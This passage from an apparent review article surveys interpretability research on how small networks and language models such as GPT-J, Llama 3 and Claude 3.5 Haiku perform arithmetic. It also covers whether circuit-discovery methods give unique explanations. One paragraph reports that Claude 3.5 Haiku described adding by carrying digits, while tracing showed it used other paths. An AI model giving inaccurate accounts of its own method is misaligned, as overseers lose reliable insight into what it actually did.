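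*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that such networks use representations. A representation assigns a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each rearrangement, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and then multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer c. The score for c is the sum of the result's diagonal entries, which is highest when c is right. This generalises the Clock, since for modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's logit.

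Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same design on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They found neurons that sort rearrangements into cosets. A typical neuron helps detect whether the card that starts in place 5 ends in place 1. The first rearrangement sends that card to one of five places, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on the place. The second rearrangement brings a card to place 1 from one of the same five places, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two values cancel exactly when the places match, so a total of zero means that the card from place 5 has reached place 1. All the rearrangements that give the neuron the same value form a coset. The 25 combinations of starting and final place together identify every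 rearrangement.

Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks of this kind. Removing the neurons that showed no coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. They also tried interventions that their account predicted would help or harm. Reversing the sign of one input's values reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which lets a single neuron respond to totals on both sides of zero, reduced the loss, an improvement the representation account had not predicted.

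Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the same neurons. In the main case for five cards, the matrices act on five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each matrix reorders these vectors in the same way that the corresponding rearrangement reorders the cards. Weights built from such a set follow a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues reported, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues reported. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a neuron's weights for one input have both properties, they must come from such a set.

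The combined account explains why one representation appeared in trained networks much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues calculate that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rare one.

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning each into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If an account leaves out important parts of the calculation, the program has to use the worst case for them, which lowers the guarantee. Across 100 networks, the coset account's guarantee was always 0%. The combined account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For roughly half the networks its guarantee was 0%, and many of these departed from the account in identifiable ways. Wu and colleagues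 claim to understand only about half of the networks, although all 100 had both of the properties reported earlier.

Unlike the researchers in the Clock and Pizza dispute, who were comparing separate networks, the two groups here gave different accounts of the same kind of network, and both were partly right. Two published algorithms for one task are therefore weak evidence of two mechanisms until someone checks whether a single network can fit both descriptions.

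### Causal abstraction

Stander and colleagues modelled their interventions on causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger, Potts and Icard set out in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023). It defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model, with a variable for each intermediate result, and matches each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable always has the same effect as intervening on the matching part.

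Suppose a network adds three numbers. A researcher thinks that it adds the first two and then the third, and that a certain group of neurons holds the intermediate sum. She runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 but replaces the values of those neurons with their values from a run on 4 + 5 + 7. If she is right, the network will compute 9 + 3 and answer 12. If the neurons hold the sum of the last two numbers instead, it will compute 1 + 12 and answer 13. If they play no part, it will still answer 6.

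The same method can distinguish an ideal Clock from an ideal Pizza. Modulo 12, both 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 equal 2. A Clock's intermediate value is the point for the sum, which is the same in both runs, so swapping it between them doesn't change the output. A Pizza's intermediate value is the midpoint between the points for the two inputs. Putting the midpoint for 1 + 1 into the run on 8 + 6 raises the logit of the right answer from 0.87 to 1.

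By this standard, two networks share an algorithm if the same causal model is an abstraction of both. The answer still depends on how detailed a model the researcher chooses. Passing a limited set of interventions can also be weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm as described, and got results in the same direction as theirs.

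### Which differences matter

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argued in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2009) that no general rule for sorting all programs into groups, one group for each algorithm, can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". The rule would have to be an equivalence relation, which means, among other things, that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. But judgements about sameness vary between people and depend on what the comparison is for.

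A program can add two 20-digit numbers by column addition, looking up the sum of the two digits in each column in a small table and carrying. A second program does the same with blocks of two digits and a larger table, a third with blocks of three, and so on. Each looks like a minor variation on the one before. The last program treats all 20 digits as a single block, so it looks up the whole answer and never carries. If every small step preserved the algorithm, column addition and a complete lookup table would be the same algorithm.

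This rules out one all-purpose answer, so the researcher has to choose which relation between the programs to ask about. It doesn't make every answer arbitrary, because relations such as "both have the same block size" and "both use carrying" are definite. The first helps predict how much memory a program needs, and the second helps predict whether an error in one block can spread to the next.

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro argued in *Multiple Realizations* (2000) that two things realize a capacity differently only if they differ in properties that contribute causally to it. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour realize cork removal in the same way, and so do a steel and an aluminium corkscrew of the same design, if both metals are rigid enough. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two wings realize it differently, because they draw the cork by different means.

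Thomas Polger and Shapiro developed the test further in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two things must belong to the same kind under one classification and to different kinds under another. The features that separate them must be among those that put them in the shared kind. The difference must also be more than the ordinary variation within that kind, such as one corkscrew working slightly better than another.

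The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from different starting weights fail this test. Their frequencies contribute to the answers, but the differences between them look like ordinary variation within a single design. Disc and torus networks are better candidates for different realizers. Both add correctly, but they combine the two inputs differently, which is central to how they add and affects which pairs are hard for them. Networks with trainable attention are harder to classify because they are spread between the extremes and neither version of the test provides a cut-off.

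## How language models add numbers

Unlike the small networks trained only on modular addition, a language model learns ordinary addition while learning to predict all kinds of text, so researchers must first find the parts involved in addition among billions of weights. Many models also represent short numbers as single tokens. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, have one token for each number from 0 to 999, so nothing in the token for 226 shows that the number ends in 6. To use column addition, such a model would first have to recover the separate digits.

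### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined whether language models do arithmetic by a general procedure or by recalling sums from their training text. The study tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations, using numbers from 0 to 300. (The number before the B gives the model's weights in billions; GPT-J has six billion.) The most detailed results are for Llama3-8B, which gets 97% of these additions right.

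They located the circuit by activation patching. For example, they inserted one component's output from "21 + 17 =" into a run on "226 − 68 =" and checked whether 158 became less likely or 38 more likely. They tried this on 100 prompts for each operation, all of which the model answered correctly.

Very few attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, turned out to matter, and addition needs only six. Three of these serve all four operations, and each copies one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. MLP layers perform most of the remaining computation. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit reproduced 97% of the model's performance on addition by their measure. They also trained a probe, a small program that reads information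 from the activations, to find the answer. It succeeded only at the last position and only from about halfway through the network onward, where the circuit consists entirely of MLP layers.

Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed pattern to the model's running calculation, in proportion to the neuron's activation. Nikankin and colleagues found that 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct arithmetic. They plotted each neuron's activation against the two input numbers and saw that many neurons followed simple rules. They call these heuristic neurons. The main kinds of rule are:

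- Range rules, which apply when an input or the result lies between two limits. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180.
- Remainder rules, which apply when a number leaves a particular remainder on division, for instance when the first input is even.
- Digit patterns, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.

Some neurons raise the logits of answers that fit their rule. Others respond to only one input and seem to supply information to later layers.

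A language model can solve an arithmetic problem by combining several rules, none of which is enough to identify the answer alone. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron raises the logits of every answer from 150 to 180, another does so for every answer ending in 8, and a third for every answer that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, and of these only 158 satisfies the third. The model doesn't need to apply the rules in any order, because each adds to the logits and the model picks the answer with the highest total.

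To see how common such neurons are, the researchers wrote a program that compares the prompts that activate a neuron most with the prompts that fit a rule. They counted the neuron as following the rule if the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons followed at least one rule.

Two ablation experiments tested whether the rules explain the answers. In the first, the researchers removed all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell by 29% on average, from a baseline of 95%, and it usually fell less on other prompts. Accuracy should fall only partly if other rules still support the right answer. In the second, they identified the rules that applied to a particular sum and removed neurons from all of them. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not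 apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules did apply brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and in copies saved during training.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules whose combined effect is usually right, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. The case against memorisation is strong because one neuron contributes to many different sums, but the case against an algorithm is weaker. The heuristics add up partial evidence until one answer leads. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem works the same way in small networks, and McCracken and colleagues call that an algorithm. The heuristics also don't explain how the model first combines the two numbers. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 can respond to 226 − 68 only if something has already combined 226 and 68.

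### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for that missing step, mostly in GPT-J and with numbers from 0 to 99. To see how the model represents a single number, they first applied a Fourier transform to the activations after the first layer. It showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and they added a period of 100 to this set. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it carries information about the last digit, while a wave with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The activations also changed steadily in one direction as the number grew.

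A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The researchers therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a generalised helix with four circles and one line:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The brackets hold nine values, and the matrix C converts them into the model's much longer list of activations. To check that the model uses this structure, the researchers gave it a sum, such as 23 + 34, and replaced the activation for 23 with the helix's approximation for another number, such as 41. If the helix preserves the information the model uses to add, the logit of 75 should rise. On average, the logit of the new answer rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation. A general-purpose statistical summary with the same number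 of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the calculation then goes as follows:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the possible answers.

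Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the Clock algorithm, because the angle for a + b on each circle is the sum of the angles for a and b. The evidence for the helices is stronger than the evidence for the Clock algorithm, because the researchers could not isolate the calculation that combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, and small networks can produce waves in a + b without multiplying their inputs, a step the Clock algorithm requires.

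GPT-J's mistakes support the periodic account. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The answers that were 10 too low were not especially common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against forgotten carries as the cause. The model's logits for the possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the answers 10 above and 10 below the right one also have high logits.

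The account fits some other tasks, and Llama3.1-8B, less well. The nine-value helix did worse than the all-purpose summary on three of five other tasks, including multiplying a number by 1.5. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for a + b explained less of the calculation than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm and that the Clock could be one of several methods working together.

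### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reached a third description with a different method. *Circuit Tracing* introduces this method, which replaces the MLP layers with more interpretable components trained to approximate them. The units of these components, called features, often respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. Researchers can then follow how features influence one another as the model produces a particular answer.

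Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other finds the last digit, combining a 6 and a 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. The model doesn't have to carry a digit, because the estimate only needs to narrow the sum to ten consecutive numbers. Only one number from 88 to 97, for example, ends in 5.

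The last-digit path relies on features that act like entries in a table of one-digit sums. These features also work outside arithmetic exercises, in contexts the model has not seen before, which makes them quite different from stored sums. For example, the feature for 6 + 9 was active when the model was about to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so the correct year, 1995, ends in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

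When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace showed none of these steps. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights that no text describes. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about its mechanism. The traces are also limited, because they describe a substitute that only approximates the real model, and Anthropic says its method reveals only part of what happens inside.

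### Why a spike is not enough

The helix account begins with spikes in a Fourier transform, where waves of particular periods stand out from their neighbours. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that language models can have the same spikes without representing numbers in the same way.

The embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined. These included large transformers such as Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, and older methods that only assign a list of numbers to each word. The spikes appeared even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

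The researchers then trained several networks, each with about 300 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens. For each network, they tested whether a linear probe, which can only draw straight boundaries between groups, could predict a number's remainder from its embedding. They report the results as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect score.

| System | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | Kappa, remainder on division by 2 | Kappa, remainder on division by 10 |
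|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Number frequencies alone | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory. Its period-10 waves were stronger than the transformer's, but the probe could not distinguish a number ending in 7 from one ending in 8. A kappa of 85, by contrast, means the probe got the last digit right for about 86% of numbers.

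Fu and colleagues prove that if numbers are grouped by last digit and the embeddings in each group are averaged, the total strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers depends only on how far apart the ten averages are. If the averages coincide, the strength is zero and no linear probe can beat chance. A linear probe therefore needs some strength at that period to beat chance, but the strength does not measure how widely the members of each group scatter around their average. If they scatter widely enough, the groups overlap.

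Their proof uses a simple family of examples, in which the embedding of a number is a single value:

e(n) = A · (last digit) + B · (the number without its last digit)

With A = 1 and B = 0.01, the number 237 gets the value 7.23. Every number ending in 7 lies between 7 and 8, so nine cuts along the line separate all ten groups. If B is 10 instead, each number's value is the number itself, so 237 lies between 236 and 238, and no nine cuts can separate the groups. The averages of neighbouring groups are 1 apart in both cases, so the strength at a period of 10 is the same. Something similar happens in the LSTM across many dimensions. Its groups were about a hundred times less distinct than the transformer's by a standard measure of separation.

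The training data also affect the two properties differently. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the original frequencies. A transformer trained on this text still developed the spikes, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. The spikes depend only on how often each number appears, while readable remainders depend on which words and other numbers appear nearby. Architecture also matters, since the probe's accuracy on the LSTM rose above chance when the researchers added connections that let information bypass a layer.

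Shared spikes are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Fu and colleagues criticize several earlier studies on this point, including one by Nanda and colleagues. The criticism applies less to studies that also included interventions on the network. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies, and Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the helix.

### Months and weekdays in base 10

A language model can contain information in a form that suits a calculation and still not use it. Language models arrange the months in a circle, much as the small networks arranged the numbers they added, and a model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway round that circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in any other sum, and then converts 14 to February.

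The researchers tested months, weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100. For each task, they looked for a few directions in the activations that carry one quantity, such as the starting month, so that they could swap that quantity between prompts without changing the rest. For instance, if they replaced April in "two months after April" with October from another prompt, the model should answer December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, these swaps worked more than 95% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, the starting month was much harder to swap, and the answer had begun to appear. Ordinary addition showed a similar pattern, which suggested that all four tasks share a step.

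They confirmed this by patching between tasks. Inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February, about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. Inserting the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made it answer 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. The model also represented 3 and 15 differently at this stage, although both correspond to March, so it had not yet subtracted the 12. The circle of months was visible at the starting month's position, but at the last position a circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

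This two-step process explains some of the model's failures. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. Among patches from month questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, 63% still produced the right sum, such as 30. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works.

The researchers found 28 neurons that carry out much of the addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18's MLP. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the group with a period of 2 indicates an even number, and those with periods of 5, 10 and 20 each indicate a remainder of 2 when the sum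 is divided by the period. When the researchers removed just the two neurons with a period of 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers such as 21 and 23.

Feucht and colleagues found these same periodic directions using ordinary sums, then used them to change the model's sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed accordingly, but the researchers had to make the changes ten times stronger than the natural signal, which suggests that these directions do not control the answer alone.

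### Rival mechanisms or partial views

The studies cover different models and numbers, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Study | Models | Numbers and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | 0 to 300, four operations |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Mainly GPT-J, with checks on Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B | 0 to 99, mainly addition |
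| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 to 99, addition |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 to 100, addition, months, weekdays and hours |
| Fu and colleagues | Many, from 124 million to 671 billion weights | Mainly embeddings of 0 to 999 |

Two of the studies tested GPT-J under very different conditions. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and told the model to output only a number, and it got 80.5% of sums right. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 with no instruction, and it got 23% right. Both groups patched only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the circuit Nikankin and colleagues found describes how GPT-J succeeds on a minority of sums. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100.

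Much of the apparent disagreement comes from looking at different parts of one calculation. A neuron that responds at the peak of a wave with a period of 10 looks like a last-digit rule, while one that responds to a wave with a period of 100, or to the straight part of the helix, looks like a range rule. The last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku matches the short periods, and the rough-size path matches the long ones. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B connect the descriptions most directly. On its own, a neuron that responds to even sums is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, but together the neurons of each period indicate the sum's position on a circle.

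"Bag of heuristics" and "Clock algorithm" can thus describe the same network at different levels of detail, but the two descriptions overlap only partly. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features as only part of a more complex mechanism, and their categories include remainders on division by 7 and 11, which do not fit the helix's periods.

The models may still differ in how their neurons produce the sum. GPT-J has simple MLP layers, while the Llama 3 models have gated ones, which compute two values for each neuron and multiply them. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, one value depended on the starting point and the other on the number of steps in about 17 of the 28 neurons. These neurons could therefore multiply information about the two inputs directly, as the Clock's trigonometry requires. For ordinary sums, both values depended on both inputs in all 28 neurons. GPT-J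 has no such multiplication in its MLP layers, so it must build the helix for a + b in another way. The two models may therefore share a representation and a sequence of steps but carry out the central step differently.

These findings do not establish how newer models add. GPT-J dates from 2021, Pythia from 2023, and the Llama 3 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024. Feucht and colleagues say they do not assume that their mechanism exists outside Llama-3.1-8B. Some models receive each digit as a separate token and must first combine the digits into a number, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that their conclusions might not hold for these models.

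Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) offer indirect evidence from more recent models in *Close enough?*, although they studied multiplication and looked only at answers. They gave five small models 16,991 problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the right one were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. A model that tracks a period of 2 more reliably than a period of 10 would make such errors. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B was slightly more accurate overall, at 60.8% against 56.4%, but its wrong tens digits matched the right ones in this way only 69.5% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B matched at the rate expected by chance. Gemma receives digits separately, as the Qwen models do, so tokenisation alone cannot explain the difference. However, Gemma solved only 28.8% of the problems, and many of its errors may have been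 close to guesses.

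## Repeated searches for the mechanism inside one network

Comparisons such as the one between GPT-J and Llama 3 assume that a search of a network finds the mechanism the network uses, and that a second search would find the same one. Suppose a researcher finds different circuits for the same task in models A and B. If a second search of model A would also have found a new circuit, the difference may come from the search rather than from the models.

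### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and check each one. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 only when exactly one input is 1. The researchers looked for explanations built from logic gates such as AND and OR.

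The searches used the two usual methods. One method starts with a location. The researcher finds a circuit that gives the right answers on its own, then works out what each neuron in it does. The other starts with an algorithm. The researcher writes down a way to compute XOR, then looks for neurons that respond to interventions as causal abstraction requires. Each method can fail to give a unique result at either step, and here both methods failed at both steps.

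| Question about one XOR network | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many circuits compute XOR perfectly? | 85 |
| How many sets of gates fit each circuit? | 536 on average |
| How many algorithms fit the network? | Both of the two tested |
| In how many ways do they map onto its neurons? | 159 for the two together |

A circuit from a second XOR network shows how this happens. Its first layer has two neurons, whose activations are highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one input is 1, and lowest when both are 1. To treat a neuron as a logic gate, the researcher has to choose a cut-off and count any activation above it as 1. With a cut-off of −0.003, the first neuron is a NAND gate, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. With a cut-off of 0.321, it is a NOR gate, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. The second neuron can also be either gate. XOR is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0. The researcher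 can therefore assign NAND to the first neuron and NOR to the second, or the other way round, and the rest of the circuit fits both accounts. Further choices for the later neurons bring the total to 24 explanations of this circuit.

Some of this ambiguity comes from requiring neurons to be described as logic gates. Each of these neurons has three levels, depending on how many inputs are 1, and a description that allowed three values would not have to choose between NAND and NOR. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the added random noise, so there are few cases where two explanations could differ. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

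But larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful without being unique, if it predicts what the network will do and helps people change it. Usefulness isn't enough to show that two networks have different mechanisms, because the explanation found for each network might also fit the other.

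### Different circuits that do the same work

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for a word-copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target.

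The search method, called ACDC, needs a corrupted copy of each prompt. The researchers made each copy by replacing the repeated five words with new ones, so that nothing indicates the target. ACDC then patches the model's connections one at a time with signals from the corrupted prompt, discards those that barely affect the output, and keeps the rest as the circuit.

The researchers drew the words for their prompts from four bands, grouped by how often each word occurs in the training text, and added a fifth condition with a natural mix. They searched each model three times per condition, using new words and prompts for each search, which gave 75 circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

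| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

Searching Pythia-1.4B once per word-frequency band yields circuits that share little more than a third of their connections. But two searches within the same band yield circuits that overlap hardly more than that, and on average the circuits work almost as well on other bands as on their own. The differences between bands are therefore not good evidence that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this apparent division "phantom specialization".

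Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in the four models with more than 70 million weights. Connections that appeared in all five recovered much less, only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. This suggests that large models have spare routes and that each search keeps only some of them.

The common connections included the parts that earlier research had linked to copying. In that account, some attention heads record at each position which word came just before it. Others, called induction heads, attend to an earlier position whose recorded word matches the current word, and copy the word at that position. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that showed this copying pattern belonged to the part common to all conditions.

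The paper's evidence is also weaker than it looks for the claim that connections specific to one band helped on other bands almost as much as on their own (97% as much in Pythia-1.4B). The reported gains equal the whole gap between the common part and the complete circuit, so the test seems to have added all the remaining connections, including many that several bands share. The test therefore repeats the comparison of accuracies in the table.

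In one experiment that did not depend on ACDC, the researchers took the model's internal state at the last position in a prompt from one band and inserted it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, as it did when both prompts came from the same band. The swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the model may already have found the target. The result is therefore better evidence that the bands share a format for the answer than that they share a way of finding it.

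A smaller repetition used a grammar task, choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence. It also produced different circuits that transferred well.

### A case where the mechanisms did differ

These results would mean little if the tests could not detect a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the network has to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

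Seven networks learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers removed either the attention heads or the MLPs from the later layers. In six of the networks, removing the heads damaged only the copying and removing the MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules clearly depended on different parts.

The researchers then ran the same search on those six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule also transferred almost perfectly, while connections specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other. The method can thus detect different mechanisms when they differ this much.

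It might miss subtler cases. The control networks had four layers, and the task forced two separate solutions on them, whereas a language model might combine two mechanisms that share most of their parts. ACDC also makes one decision about each connection for the whole prompt, so it cannot detect when two bands use the same connection at different positions. Within these limits, the transfer test on the copying task was fairly sensitive, with an 80% chance of detecting a home advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It found small advantages, which largely disappeared when the researchers replaced the signals on the discarded connections with zeros. In the larger models, however, this also cut the circuits' accuracy nearly to nothing, which left little room for an advantage to show. When the researchers used averages instead of zeros, the advantages were no longer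 statistically significant, although in the three largest models they were bigger than before.

Successful transfer also doesn't show that the model has only one mechanism. For example, a network could contain both the addition table and the column procedure, each able to add two-digit numbers alone. One search might keep the table and another the procedure, and both circuits would pass every transfer test on two-digit sums. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that their results are consistent with several independent routes. The shared copying heads make a single mechanism plausible, but to test this, researchers would have to remove several circuits together and see whether the ability remains.

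### Circuits that fail to transfer

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) reached a different conclusion by changing the form of the task. They studied GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, writing several variants of each task. In one task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". Variants add a third person, use the passive voice or replace the names with labels such as "Person X". In another, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains.

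The search method, EAP-IG, estimates how much each connection contributes to the answer, and the researchers kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit. They then tested each circuit on other variants of the task. A transfer failed if the circuit did worse on the new variant than the circuit found on that variant, by more than a margin for noise.

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
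|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding the object in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred both ways in 43 of the 136 pairs (32%), which is why Rai and colleagues say that circuits were faithful to other variants in fewer than half of the pairs. When each direction is counted separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded.

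Circuits may transfer in only one direction because the mechanism for a harder variant includes the one for an easier variant. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two failed on sums of three. The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are better evidence of different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues also grouped prompts by the connections that mattered most for each, without using the variant labels. For these seven pairs, at least 87% of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For the other pairs, circuits found on the groups showed no consistently clearer pattern than circuits found on random groups.

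Some of the losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on its own prompts (1 matches the full model), but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth box. Rai and colleagues estimated noise by resampling the test prompts for a fixed circuit. They did not repeat the search, so it is unknown how well two circuits found on the same variant would transfer. Search noise alone is unlikely to have caused a loss this large, since transfer between repeated searches in Pythia was nearly perfect, but those searches used another method.

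Rai and colleagues also show that a circuit that scores well may contain more than one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A search using an equal mix of both kinds of prompt then found a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. This circuit combined the two mechanisms, with 15% of its connections found only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both.

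### Changing the researcher's settings

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) set out to test whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. The study kept the model (GPT-2 Small) and the task (naming the recipient) fixed and varied the choices a researcher has to make, such as how to score connections, what to put in place of a removed signal, how to measure success and how large a circuit to allow. Every option came from published software.

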